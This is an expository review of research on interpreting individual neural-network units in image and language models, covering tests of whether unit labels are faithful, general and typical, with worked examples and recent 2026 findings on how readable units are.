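### How many units a behavior needs

Since one unit is often too few, recent work on language models has looked for the smallest group that accounts for a behavior. Arora and colleagues did this for subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, using incomplete sentences such as "The secretaries near the cars", after which the model should prefer "have" to "has". They measured the preference m as the difference between the model's scores for the two verbs. To test a group of units C, they let those units work normally and fixed all others to their average activation.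 The group's *faithfulness* is

(m with only C working − m with nothing working) / (m with everything working − m with nothing working)

where "nothing working" means that every unit is fixed to its average. A value of 1 means that the group alone fully restores the preference. They then did the reverse, fixing the group and letting everything else work. The same ratio, which they call *completeness*, should now be close to 0.

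Suppose m is 4 in the intact model and 0 when every unit is fixed. If m is 3.8 with only the chosen group working, faithfulness is 0.95. If it is 0.2 with only the rest working, completeness is 0.05. The completeness test matters most here because it would reveal backup units outside the group. The sentiment unit failed a comparable test because a classifier worked just as well with the other 4,095 units.

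About 200 of the model's more than 450,000 MLP units came close to perfect scores on both measures. This count includes a unit twice if it appears at two positions in the sentence, so there may be fewer distinct units. But the test sentences follow simple templates, and fixing a unit at its average preserves whatever all the sentences have in common. The 200 units therefore account only for how the model distinguishes singular from plural in these sentences, not for everything it needs to produce a grammatical sentence. Arora and colleagues also tested questions that require the model to get from a city to its state and then to the state's capital. Small sets of units represented the state, and changing their activations changed the answer.

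A model's behavior in general depends on many more units. Tigges and colleagues set the weakest 92.2% of their model's activations to zero for each token, which raised its prediction error by only 2.9%. The strongest units differ from token to token, so this does not mean that the model could do without most of its units. The number kept for each token is still large. In the blog post *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many units each of 23 open models needed per token to keep the increase in error to the same 2.9%. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of units needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but their number rose about twentyfold. Explaining a single prediction would therefore mean examining more units in a larger model.

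Facts are spread across units too. Shone and Dunlap found that making a language model get a fact wrong usually takes changes to many units. They report that these units generally represent concepts related to the fact, so people can still see how the model arrives at it, even though this spread had been one of the standard arguments against studying units at all. In one of their examples, a unit in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct promotes the word "John" both when the prompt is about the author of the fourth Gospel and when it is about a password-cracking program called John the Ripper. The unit has a clear function but isn't specific to either fact, and a model could presumably produce "John" in either case with help from other units.

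### Why another run can place the concept elsewhere

Training rewards good predictions, however a network divides the computation among its units, so a unit that is redundant in one network may not recur in another. If a network retains a concept after losing the unit best known for tracking it, another network could perform equally well without ever having such a unit.

A small invented calculation shows how different two equally good networks can be. Let s be the sentiment of a text, scaled to have a variance of 1. In run A, one unit has exactly the activation s. In run B, ten units each have the activation s + e, where e is unrelated variation of the same size as s and independent from unit to unit. Later parts of network B take the average of the ten. Most of the unrelated variation cancels out, and the average has a correlation with s of

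1 / √(1 + 1/10) ≈ 0.95

The sentiment can therefore be read from network B almost as accurately as from network A. Removing one of B's ten units also does little damage, because the other nine together still have a correlation of 1 / √(1 + 1/9) ≈ 0.95 with s. But each unit alone has a correlation of only 1 / √2 ≈ 0.71 with s, and therefore with the sentiment unit of network A. A researcher who searched B for the counterpart of A's unit would find only ten mediocre matches. If the two arrangements predict text about equally well, the starting weights and the order of the data can determine which one develops, and mixtures are also possible.

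Training methods can change how much a network relies on single units. Dropout, a common technique, switches off random units at each training step, which penalizes a network for depending on any one of them. Morcos and colleagues reasoned that a network could withstand this by copying information into just enough other units. When Zhou and colleagues applied dropout to the last convolutional layer of their AlexNet, removing a single unit from that layer did much less damage to the class it affected most, and far fewer of the layer's units matched a recognizable concept. Overall accuracy was only 2% lower.

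When a unit is redundant, a network can arrange the same information differently, but it doesn't have to. The original sentiment model and both reproductions concentrated a great deal of information about sentiment in one unit, although the other units were evidently enough without it. Radford and colleagues did not settle why, but they suggested that sentiment is especially useful for predicting the rest of a review, and that an LSTM's gates, which act on each cell separately, may favor giving a concept its own cell.

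The link between what a unit responds to and which classes depend on it may carry over to a new network even when the units do not. Zhou and colleagues trained five AlexNets from different starting weights. Using units from three of them, they trained a classifier to predict which of the 365 classes would lose the most accuracy if a unit were removed, based on how well the unit's activation matched each concept in a fixed list. The classifier was right for 38.67% of units from the other two networks. So if a new network has a bed unit, that unit is likely to matter for bedrooms there too.

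## Does a unit's label hold on other inputs?

The simplest way to test a label is to keep the network unchanged and look at the same unit on different data. Researchers at Google did this with the language model BERT and found that a unit could have a clear but different meaning on each of several collections of text.

### One unit, four collections of text

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, ran 624,712 sentences through BERT base. The sentences came from four corpora: Quora questions, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, a random sample of Wikipedia, and online novels. For each sentence, they recorded the final hidden state at a marker that BERT adds to the start of every input. This state is a list of 768 numbers, and they treated each position as a unit. They then read the ten sentences with the highest values for a unit.

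On the Quora questions, unit 221 was most active for questions about the meaning of songs. On the question-answering passages, its top sentences began with a date and described an event, such as a battle or a band's new contract. In the novels, its top sentences described characters taking things out of a briefcase, a pocket or a coat. Someone who saw the top sentences from only one dataset could have labeled the unit confidently, but would not have guessed what it responded to in the other two.

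To find out how common this was, the researchers chose units at random. As controls, they used the ten sentences furthest along a random direction, meaning a random mixture of all 768 coordinates, and ten random sentences. Two annotators judged each set, knowing its corpus but not whether it contained top sentences or random ones. Both found a pattern in 20 of 25 sets for units (80%), 27 of 33 for random directions (82%), and 4 of 29 sets of random sentences (14%). Across the four corpora, the researchers counted an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per unit, whereas the figure would have been close to 1 if labels had carried over.

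The sample was small, with only five to eight units per corpus, but the result for random directions is hard to dismiss. Although a random rotation had removed most of AlexNet's concept detectors, random directions in BERT's final hidden state looked as meaningful as individual units. A coherent set of top-activating sentences is therefore no evidence that a particular unit represents anything.

Bolukbasi and colleagues show that reading top examples can mislead, but their result may not apply to MLP units, because the "neurons" they studied are coordinates of the hidden state. They also don't show how often an MLP unit's label would change from one corpus to another.

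In *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers*, Neo, Cohen and Barez (2024) argue that the MLP units they studied in GPT-2 and the Pythia models may not have this problem. They chose units whose output weights strongly promote a single word, such as "only" or "number", and expected these to behave consistently in any context. They also drew their examples from the Pile, a mixture of code, books, academic writing and other text, and each set of top examples came from at least two of its component datasets, usually three to five. This is more reassuring than using a single corpus, but they did not label the same unit separately on each dataset, the test that exposed the problem in BERT. They also concede that they studied only each unit's strongest activations, which could all come from one kind of text.

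### Why each corpus gave a different pattern

One of three explanations Bolukbasi and colleagues give is that the corpora occupy regions of BERT's hidden-state space separate enough that a linear classifier could usually identify which corpus a sentence came from. Two sentences can have the same value for unit 221 and still differ greatly in the other 767 coordinates. The unit's values often differed between corpora too. The ranges of a unit's top ten activations in two corpora overlapped only 38% of the time. In the remaining cases, every top sentence from one corpus activated the unit more strongly than any sentence from the other. A label based on the corpus with weaker activations would then describe activations that are only moderate in the other corpus.

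The researchers think patterns appear at all because BERT gives similar sentences similar hidden states, so that sentences on one topic form a cluster. The sentences furthest along almost any direction are then likely to include several from the same cluster. To test this, they compared the distances among a unit's top sentences with the distances from those sentences to their nearest neighbors. On a scale from 0 to 1, the two sets of distances overlapped by 0.026 for units with a pattern and 0.010 for units without one. Both overlaps are small, so clustering may be only part of the explanation.

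Annotators also differ in how readily they see patterns. One found 23 patterns in 40 sets of sentences, while another found 40 in 25.

The researchers then distinguish three ways in which a network might represent a concept such as mathematics:

- *Global*: sentences become more mathematical along some direction, whatever the starting point.
- *Dataset-level*: such a direction exists, but it works only in the region that one corpus occupies.
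- *Local*: mathematical sentences form a cluster, but no direction leads to more and more of them.

A unit's label can leave out the dataset only if it names a global concept, one that holds across datasets. To look for such concepts, the researchers sorted each corpus into five equal groups by a unit's activation and checked whether a word became steadily more or less common from one group to the next. By chance, 2/5!, or 1.7%, of unit-word pairs would show such a trend. Between 23% and 30% did within a single corpus, but only 1.9% did in all four. If the trends in the four corpora were unrelated, about 0.5% of pairs would show one in all four, which is the product of the four rates. Some trends do carry over, then, but only a small minority. The words that showed trends most often were common ones like "can", "is" and "was".

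Even a very large corpus contains only some of the inputs a network could process. In *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization*, Baeumel, Vijayakumar and colleagues (2023) synthesized inputs that did not have to be real words for 924 of BERT's hidden-state coordinates. These inputs produced an average activation of 42.5, compared with 1.3 for the real word that activated each coordinate most strongly. The researchers conclude that words cannot capture what these units encode. However, the synthesized inputs were not close to any word, so BERT would never receive them from ordinary text, and a label can be useful without covering them.

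### Testing a description for false alarms and misses

A written description of a unit can be used to predict how the unit will respond to new text. The prediction is wrong if the unit is inactive on text that fits the description (a false alarm) or active on text that does not (a miss). Huang and colleagues tested for both errors in 300 descriptions that GPT-4 wrote for MLP units in GPT-2 XL, all with a score of at least 0.8.

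To find false alarms, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit a description and put each into a sentence. To find misses, they searched a large corpus for text that activated the unit and asked GPT-3.5 whether it fit the description. They then computed

precision = (inputs that fit and activate the unit) / (all inputs that fit)

recall = (inputs that fit and activate the unit) / (all inputs that activate the unit)

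The descriptions had an average precision of 0.64 and an average recall of 0.50, even though they came from the best-scoring 0.6%. One unit was described as "days of the week", but it was active on "Wednesday" and not on "Thursday", and it was also active in a sentence about Philadelphia.

The low recall may exaggerate the problem, because Huang and colleagues counted any activation above zero. A description that accounts for strong activations but not very weak ones would have low recall. The low precision is a more serious problem, because more than a third of the inputs that fit a description did not activate the unit at all.

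The researchers also tested whether the model uses these units as their descriptions suggest. Given "The year after 2023 is", the model should answer 2024. If some units carry the year, then giving them the activations they have for "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to 2001. In tests like this with numbers, verb tenses and capital cities, units chosen by their GPT-4 descriptions usually had no more effect than the same number of random units. Units chosen because their activations followed the relevant words had a much larger effect, but the researchers picked them using the test inputs, which gave these units an advantage. No single unit changed the model's behavior in any of the tasks. That alone doesn't prove a label wrong, since other units may carry the same information, but redundancy can't explain why groups of units chosen by description did little better than random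 groups.

### What the top examples leave out

An invented example shows how a label can fit all of a unit's top examples and still be wrong about most of what the unit does. Suppose that researchers run a comma unit on a million tokens, with these results:

| Activation | Tokens after a comma | Other tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest 0.1% | 1,000 | 0 |
| Weaker but active | 7,000 | 32,000 |
| Inactive | 42,000 | 918,000 |

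The top 20 examples all contain a comma, and so do the top 1,000. But the unit is active on 40,000 tokens, and only 8,000 of them follow a comma, so the label "comma" has a recall of 20%. Its precision is 16%, because the unit is active on 8,000 of the 50,000 tokens that follow a comma.

Adding a few random examples to the test would probably not reveal the problem. The label is wrong about 74,000 tokens, or 7.4% of the total. The chance that five random tokens include none of these is 0.926⁵, or about 68%. Huang and colleagues use a similar argument to explain how GPT-4's descriptions could score well on five top excerpts and five random ones but badly in the team's own tests.

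Real units can change their apparent meaning in this way. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* describes channel 136 in the last block of layers of the image classifier ResNet-50. This channel activates most strongly for snow and skiing, and less strongly for dog-like animals. Photographs of sled dogs might connect the two, but nobody would predict the dogs from the label "snow". Another channel in the same block responds to birds throughout most of its activation range, but to different kinds of bird at different levels. A label based on its top examples would therefore be too narrow but not badly wrong.

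Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, considers the milder case typical of language models, and notes that the share of units with one main function depends on how weak an activation one still counts. A unit for the *Titanic*, for example, is also weakly active in stories about other voyages and about steam engines.

### Do the weak activations matter?

A unit's top examples may miss much of what it adds to the residual stream, because weak activations, though individually small, can be so common that they matter in total. Suppose the comma unit's strongest 1,000 activations average 10. If the other 39,000 average 0.1, the strongest make up 10,000 of a total of 13,900, or 72%. If the others average 1, the strongest make up only 20%.

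Measurements on real networks differ on how much of a unit's effect comes from its extreme activations. In the units that Tigges and colleagues studied, most of the effect came from the top and bottom 3% of activations. For ResNet-50, *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* reports a much more even spread. The researchers switched off one channel at a time and measured how much the network's accuracy and error changed on each image. On average, the 0.2% of images that activated a channel most accounted for 1.5% of its total effect, the top 10% for 31%, and the top half for 77%. Images in the top 0.2% therefore had about eight times the effect of an average image, but there were too few of them to account for much of the total.

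The way the researchers added up these effects may overstate the importance of weak activations. They ignored whether a change helped or hurt the network, so small changes in opposite directions added up instead of canceling. Effects were also more concentrated in later layers, where the top 10% of images accounted for 39% of the total effect. The difference between the two networks may therefore reflect both what the researchers measured and how the networks work.

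Even if the language-model result holds generally and researchers can ignore the weakest activations, they still need to sample the whole range that matters, not just the top examples. The top 3% of a million tokens is 30,000 tokens, so someone who reads 20 of them has seen less than 0.1% of the activations that matter. In the invented example, at most 8,000 of those 30,000 tokens follow a comma. The label "comma" would then be wrong for nearly three quarters of the strong activations, although it fits the top 1,000 perfectly.

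The finding that a model can do without the weakest 92.2% of its activations on each token is less relevant than it seems. It compares different units on the same token, while a list of top examples compares different tokens for the same unit. An activation that is moderate for its unit may still be among the strongest on its token. The percentage also excludes a group of units that works on every token, which Tigges and colleagues left intact. inneratom-ai calculates that, with this group included, the model kept about 18% of its active units, not 7.8%.

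*Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) provides direct evidence that different parts of a unit's activation range can matter for different concepts. It compares switching units off completely with switching them off only when their activation falls in the range associated with a concept. The second method impaired the model's handling of other concepts less. If all of a unit's activations had the same meaning, it should make little difference which ones were removed. A more accurate label might therefore include a range for each concept, such as "snow above 5, dogs between 1 and 3".

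### How the tests have changed

After Huang and colleagues' work, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng tested which of 18 scoring methods can detect a bad description. They took the list of inputs that contain the right concept and either deleted half of it at random, to imitate a description that is too narrow, or doubled its length by adding random inputs, to imitate one that is too broad. A useful score should fall in both cases.

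Only five of the 18 measures reliably did so: correlation, cosine similarity, F1 (which combines precision and recall), the area under the precision–recall curve, and the intersection over union that Network Dissection had used in 2017. The share of top examples that fit a description, probably the most common measure, never fell when the researchers made the concept too broad. For example, an "animal" label fits all the top examples of a unit for pets. Correlation failed the same test when half of the inputs were top examples and half were random, as in GPT-4's original scores, but passed when all the inputs came from an ordinary random sample. So the weakness of those scores came from the choice of examples rather than the use of correlation.

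Oikarinen and colleagues also tested the scores on units whose function they already knew, such as the output units of an image classifier. On a scale where 1 means that every correct description outranks every incorrect one, correlation over ordinary samples reached 0.88, against 0.66 for the mixture of top and random examples. But if a unit is active on only one input in a thousand, an ordinary random sample of 50 will usually contain no activation, so a proper test needs far more inputs.

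Descriptions have improved along with the tests. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* describes each unit as a weighted sum of concepts. When activations predicted from the descriptions replaced the units' real ones, these descriptions scored more than three times as high as earlier ones. The agent-written descriptions of Tigges and colleagues also pass stricter tests than GPT-4's did, but their 95% accuracy is for telling activating passages from random text, and an overly broad description might also do this well. For example, "animals" would work quite well as a description of a unit for dogs, because random passages seldom mention animals.

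A label that works on ordinary text may also fail on unusual text. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks which documents Tigges and colleagues used, and suggests testing their descriptions on gibberish, on prompts meant to get around a model's safety training, and on patterns that a model can learn only from the prompt itself. One purpose of interpretability is to anticipate surprising behavior, which is most likely on inputs unlike those researchers used to write the labels.

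Researchers can also label a unit by what it adds to the residual stream. Its output weights are the same for every input, so the label depends less on the choice of corpus. It can also capture things that top examples miss. For the unit that promotes "John" for both the Gospel author and the password cracker, Shone and Dunlap note that an automated description of when the unit is active does not mention "John". But output weights do not show which inputs will activate a unit, or with which sign. This unit promotes "John" only when its activation is negative, so predicting its effect on a new text still requires knowing its activation on that text.

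## Are the well-known units typical of their network?

The best-known units drew attention because their labels are clear. The sentiment unit had by far the largest weight among 4,096 cells, and the face unit of Le and colleagues was the most accurate in its network. Even if such labels were perfect, other units in the same networks could still be impossible to interpret. To find out whether clear units are typical, researchers have to examine units that nobody chose for their clarity. In language models, the results were discouraging until 2026, when several groups reported much better ones.

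### The pessimistic record

Researchers call a unit polysemantic if it responds to several things that seem unrelated. The standard example is convolution channel 4e:55 in InceptionV1, which responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata, who helped write *Zoom In*, recalls that almost none of the units in InceptionV1's last layer were easy to interpret.

Typical units in language models also looked hard to interpret. In 2023, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic published ratings of the MLP units of a small one-layer model on a scale up to 14. Cammarata reports that the median unit scored 0, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. In the same year, an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started used GPT-4 to describe the units of GPT-2 XL and found about 1.7% of them interpretable by its most generous measure. That is roughly 5,200 of 307,200 units,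 enough to supply many good examples even though a unit picked at random would most likely be unreadable.

Earlier studies of some image models found higher shares of interpretable units. Crowd workers found a theme for about 60% of the units in each layer of a scene classifier, and Goh and colleagues judged 76% of a sample of CLIP units interpretable. But a theme only had to fit more than three quarters of a unit's top images, whereas GPT-4's descriptions had to predict activations token by token. It is therefore hard to tell how much of the gap between 1.7% and 76% is due to the networks rather than the tests.

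The leading explanation for polysemantic units was superposition, the proposal that a network represents more features than it has units by overlapping them. If this is correct, a polysemantic unit would respond to a nearly arbitrary mixture of things, and a unit with one clear meaning would be a lucky exception. Much of the field stopped studying single units and instead trained additional networks to extract features.

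### New readings of the old examples

In October 2026, Cammarata argued, as a working hypothesis, that he and his colleagues had misread this evidence. His argument starts with the unit for cats and cars. A Chinese news article, 雷峰网's *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, describes how he came to read the unit differently. The older procedure for synthesizing an image could add anything that raised the activation. Because the training photographs included many cats and dogs, whiskers and fur appeared in the synthesized images, and researchers took them for part of the unit's meaning. Cammarata's team adjusted the procedure to follow the way the activation builds up in real photographs. They also looked at what made the activation most negative. They concluded that the unit detects V shapes, such as a fox's pointed face, a flame or the spray from a fireboat, and that round things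 such as balls and wheels make it negative.

"V shape" is a better label than "cats and cars" if it predicts new cases, and nobody would have predicted a fireboat from the old label. But people can often find a common feature after seeing the images, so a more convincing test would use a set of pointed and round objects chosen in advance.

*Zoom In* had also described a circuit in which a car detector appeared to spread its signal over several unrelated dog detectors. The researchers took this to mean that the network was storing the car where later units could recover it. Cammarata now reports that no later unit reads that combination. According to 雷峰网, the supposed dog detectors respond to symmetrical objects that face the camera, as both cars and dogs often do in photographs. Cammarata says this was the only such circuit he ever saw and that, to his knowledge, nobody has published another.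 This weakens the case that networks pack concepts together arbitrarily, but one misread circuit does not rule it out.

Cammarata attributes the unreadable last layer of InceptionV1 to the network's architecture, which he thinks made the later layers overflow. He retrained the network at the same size and on the same data, but with improvements that other researchers had since introduced to help deep layers learn. In the new versions, 99–100% of the units in the last layer were easy to interpret, compared with an earlier estimate of about 5% that 雷峰网 cites. When he retrained the original architecture, the deep layers were still messy, so better tools cannot fully explain the improvement.

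雷峰网 reports that when Cammarata cut layer 3b of InceptionV1 from 480 channels to 10 and trained the network from scratch, all ten channels were readable. No residual stream lets information bypass this layer, so it should have been especially hard to read if networks overlap features when they run short of units. The ten channels did have broader roles than the original ones. One covered rings and curves that ten separate detectors had previously divided by angle, and two others covered circles.

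This may be an easy case for his view. Overlapping is supposed to work for features that rarely occur together, and curves and circles occur together in most photographs. A better test would be a shortage of units in a late layer, where units respond to particular objects. Cammarata came closer to this when he trained networks across a 300-fold range of sizes and found them broadly readable at every size. A small network might have one unit for many kinds of car, while a larger one had separate units for specific cars.

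### How unrelated things come to share a unit

Some units respond to a strange assortment of things. Cammarata attributes most of these cases to what he calls recursive generalization, in which a unit starts by responding to one thing and, during training, comes to respond to others related to those it already detects. One unit in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". 雷峰网 illustrates the idea with a unit that responds first to yellow rapeseed flowers, then to other yellow things, round things, dogs in fields of flowers and finally broccoli.

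A chain of small steps could connect almost any two things, so a plausible story about rapeseed and broccoli is weak evidence by itself. It is easier to test the order in which the offshoots appear during training, because the hypothesis predicts that each should appear only after its neighbor. Cammarata retrained the original InceptionV1 and tracked the least readable units he could find. He reports that they did expand step by step to respond to related things.

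Even if he is right about the cause, such a unit is still hard to label, because someone who knows that it responds to rapeseed will not expect it to respond to broccoli. Recursive generalization explains the combination afterwards, which helps a researcher who can watch the unit develop or examine the whole range of its responses, but not one who reads only 20 top examples.

### What the figure of 90% counts

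For language models, Cammarata's best-known estimate comes from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an Alibaba model. Each unit has two *poles*, one for the inputs that make its activation strongly positive and one for those that make it strongly negative. He estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main function, often with minor related ones, and about 7% have two related functions. He and his colleagues do not yet understand the remaining 2–4%.

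Counting poles instead of units makes a large difference. Suppose a unit is strongly positive on the names of months and strongly negative on legal terms. It counts as two clean poles, although it responds to two unrelated things. If 90% of poles were clean, and the two poles of a unit were independent, both would be clean in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of units. Many of those units could still respond to different things when positive and when negative.

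Counting this way makes sense because a unit adds its output vector to the residual stream when its activation is positive and subtracts it when negative, so later layers can distinguish the months from the legal terms. But in a gated unit, each sign of the activation can arise in two ways, and in the OLMo unit for "again" the two positive cases did not look alike. Two poles may therefore be too few for some gated units.

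The estimate also depends on how weak an activation can be and still count. Suppose a unit for the *Titanic* has a maximum activation of 20 across a million tokens. The 300 tokens that exceed 10 are all about the ship, but the top 1%, or 10,000 tokens, come mostly from stories about other voyages. The unit has one job if only activations above half the maximum count, but several related jobs if the top 1% count. Cammarata prefers to use each unit's own range rather than the same percentile for every unit. In small samples he examined more closely, about 97% of units were not arbitrary mixtures, judging by their strong activations. This doesn't mean that 97% had one main job, since units with several related jobs would also be included.

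A rater also has to decide what counts as one job. Cammarata mentions closely related idioms in two languages, which could count as one job or two. Tools can also make a unit look less coherent than it is. One tool listed unrelated jobs for the *Titanic* unit because it considered only the preceding text. A closer look showed that the unit was often active just before the word "boat".

Closer looks of this kind nearly always lower the count of polysemantic units, because researchers recheck the units that seem incoherent and reclassify some after finding a connection, but few recheck a unit that already seems coherent for inputs that don't fit. A fair estimate would need a definition of "one job" fixed in advance and controls such as random directions. inneratom-ai has announced a labeling study to test the 90% figure. Cammarata himself advises against relying too heavily on any single score.

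### Grouping activations by what they do

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues at Goodfire tried to rely less on a rater's sense of which activations belong together. They traced which earlier units drove each strong activation of a unit and which later units used it. They then grouped the activations by these connections and called each group a mode. Suppose a comma unit activates both in lists and between clauses. If the same earlier units drive it and the same later units use its output in both cases, it has one mode, even if a reader would consider the two uses different.

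*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* found that most units have either a single mode or one mode that accounts for nearly all of the unit's effect. One example is a unit for Colorado with a rare second mode for tornadoes. The paper also says that some units are genuinely polysemantic. Its conclusion, which is more cautious than its title, is that a unit's important activations serve a small number of functions and that a short description can cover them.

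The number of modes still depends on how similar researchers require two sets of connections to be before grouping them together. A stricter rule would split more units into several modes. But researchers can write the rule down and apply it equally to all units, which is hard to do with a rater's judgment.

Tigges and colleagues concentrate on strong activations because the model seems to depend on little else. Their model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, has many small MLPs, called experts, in each layer, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. As inneratom-ai explains, the chosen experts in one layer have 4,096 units between them. When Tigges and colleagues kept the 320 strongest and switched off the other 92.2%, the loss, which measures how far off the model's predictions are, rose only slightly. That justifies looking at the strong activations first, but it doesn't show that people can interpret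 the units, since a network that relies on very few units per token could still have units that nobody can describe.

The better evidence for readability is the judge model's 95% accuracy at telling passages that activate a unit from random text, but this figure also depends on the comparison. Suppose a unit is active in one of every 1,000 ordinary passages, and the judge misses 5% of the activating passages and wrongly accepts 5% of the others. Among 1,000 ordinary passages, it would usually flag the activating one, along with about 50 that do not activate the unit, so only about 2% of the flagged passages would activate it. The real rate of false alarms may be far lower than 5%, since most of the judge's errors could be misses, but it can't be determined from the accuracy alone.

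### What a unit adds

Shone and Dunlap, in work for Anthropic's fellows program, studied what a unit contributes to the model's output rather than what activates it. They found that a unit contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

To read a unit's output, they used a tool called the J-lens, which belongs to a line of work begun by Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. These researchers wanted to identify the concepts that a model is ready to put into words. Elie, in *J-space, open models*, explains the calculation. Change the residual stream slightly at layer ℓ, record how the final layer's state moves in response, and average this over many texts. The result is a matrix J_ℓ that describes the layer's typical influence on the final state. Another matrix, the unembedding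 U, turns the final state into a score for each possible next token. For a unit in layer ℓ with output vector w, the estimated effect on the scores is therefore

change in token scores = activation × U J_ℓ w

If the highest entries of U J_ℓ w belong to "John" and its variants, the unit promotes "John" when its activation is positive and suppresses it when the activation is negative. J_ℓ is an average, so the effect in a particular text may differ. A unit with a function that no single word describes, such as counting open brackets, might be hard to recognize from a list of tokens.

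The 1% and Cammarata's 90% measure different things, so they cannot be added together. A unit has only one output vector, so it can contribute two unrelated concepts at once only if that vector promotes both. Suppose a unit is positive in 60 of 100 sampled activations, where it promotes "John", and negative in the other 40, where it promotes "river". It has two functions, but it adds nothing to the 1% because it never contributes both concepts at once. A unit also does not count toward the 1% merely because it is active on unrelated inputs. The Llama unit that promotes "John" for both the Gospel author and the password cracker looks polysemantic from its inputs, but it contributes only one concept.

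The finding does address one concern about overlapping features. If units regularly added unwanted concepts along with the intended one, later layers would have to filter them out, and a researcher could not interpret a unit's contribution without knowing what the rest of the network did with those extra concepts. A rate of 1% or less suggests that this is uncommon.

Shone and Dunlap also moved units' outputs to other layers of the model and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning in most of them. A researcher can therefore compare the outputs of units many layers apart, at least within one model. Earlier work had suggested instead that representations change from one layer to the next, so that the same vector might promote "John" in layer 10 and something else in layer 25.

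Results were more modest on the input side. Shone and Dunlap chose units to detect harmful text, partly from descriptions and top examples, without training anything. These units generally did better than a search for keywords or similar passages. They usually did worse than classifiers trained on labeled examples, so a readable unit may not accurately detect the concept in its label.

Other researchers have reached compatible conclusions. Arora and colleagues found that describing a model's computation takes no more MLP units than features from a sparse autoencoder. Many researchers had adopted this kind of second network because single units seemed unusable. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) gives theoretical reasons to expect overlap in the residual stream but not in the MLP units. The residual stream needs compression much more, since in GPT-2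 medium, for example, it has 1,024 coordinates while the model has 98,304 MLP units. Linsefors also argues that overlap everywhere would create too much noise, and that the drawbacks of correcting the resulting errors would probably outweigh the benefits.

If Linsefors is right, Bolukbasi and colleagues' results for BERT need not conflict with the newer results for Qwen and Llama. The BERT "neurons" were coordinates of the hidden state, where one would expect mixtures. But Linsefors's argument rests partly on toy models and partly on a Goodfire method for breaking up a model's weights, which yielded fewer active components in the MLPs than there are units, so the argument is not fully independent of the Goodfire work.

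### Fewer units in proportion, more in number

inneratom-ai objected that all of the sparsity figures from Tigges and colleagues come from one model, and for that reason measured 23, with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. Seventeen were dense, meaning that every unit works on every token, and six had experts. With the rise in loss again limited to 2.9%, larger models in all four dense families needed a smaller share of their units but, as in Gemma 3, a larger number:

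| Dense family | Smallest and largest model (parameters) | Units needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million, 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion, 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 billion, 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 billion, 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

For explaining a whole prediction, the number of units that can't be described matters more than their share. Even if only 3% of the units in the largest Gemma model couldn't be described, a single token would involve more than 8,000 such units.

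Defenders of the unit-based approach can reply that the falling share fits their claim that a model relies on a small part of itself at a time. Larger models also start from a lower loss, so a 2.9% limit on the rise allows a smaller absolute increase, about 0.073 from a loss of 2.5 compared with 0.087 from 3.0. This stricter limit could explain some of the growth in the number of units. Researchers also rarely need to explain everything about a prediction. About 200 units, for example, were enough to account for how Llama 3.1 8B distinguishes singular from plural verbs in simple sentences.

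The study's criticisms of the original measurement are harder to dismiss. One is that the measurement leaves out the shared expert, the group of units that processes every token. With those units counted, the share of active units kept is about 18%. That somewhat overstates what the model needs, since inneratom-ai found that 12% were enough after ranking all the units together. The model is still sparse by this measure, but less so than the published figure suggests.

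Expert units may also look more selective than they are. inneratom-ai found that they seemed unusually selective, but only on the tokens that the router sent to them. When inneratom-ai instead grouped the same tokens with k-means, a standard clustering method, the units in two models looked almost as selective, so much of the apparent selectivity came from the sorting. For example, a hypothetical unit that is active on all legal words may look like a unit for "plaintiff" if it only receives tokens from one narrow group. inneratom-ai has not run this check on Goodfire's model, where the router's choice depends much less on the token itself. If Cammarata's rough impression that dense models and models with experts are equally readable holds up, the router cannot be the main explanation.

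### How much readable units explain

Several researchers doubted that the new estimates change much, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. Chris Potts of Stanford University called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch and said that it does not make the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that less than 0.01% of a leading model's internal workings is understood by anyone. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the overall picture of interpretability.

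Potts was responding to the essay, and the measurements that Tigges and colleagues published the following month partly answer the charge that its claim was a hunch. Hilton's objection remains, because a list of labels doesn't explain how the units work together. Someone could know what every instruction in a large computer program does without knowing what the whole program will do. So 90% of poles could have one main job while researchers understand only a tiny fraction of how a model works. Cammarata replied that some people had taken his claims too far, and that how much combinations of units matter is an open question.

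testingthewaters adds that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether these methods would work on models whose architectures are secret. The networks that have passed the tests so far are mostly open ones.

Whether a readable unit is typical depends on the network. Readable units were rare in GPT-2 XL when judged with the tools of 2023. In recent Qwen models, a readable unit probably resembles most of its neighbors, provided we consider strong activations and treat positive and negative ones separately. Both the tools and the models have changed since 2023, so running the newer tools on GPT-2 XL would help separate the two effects.

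### From one readable network to the next

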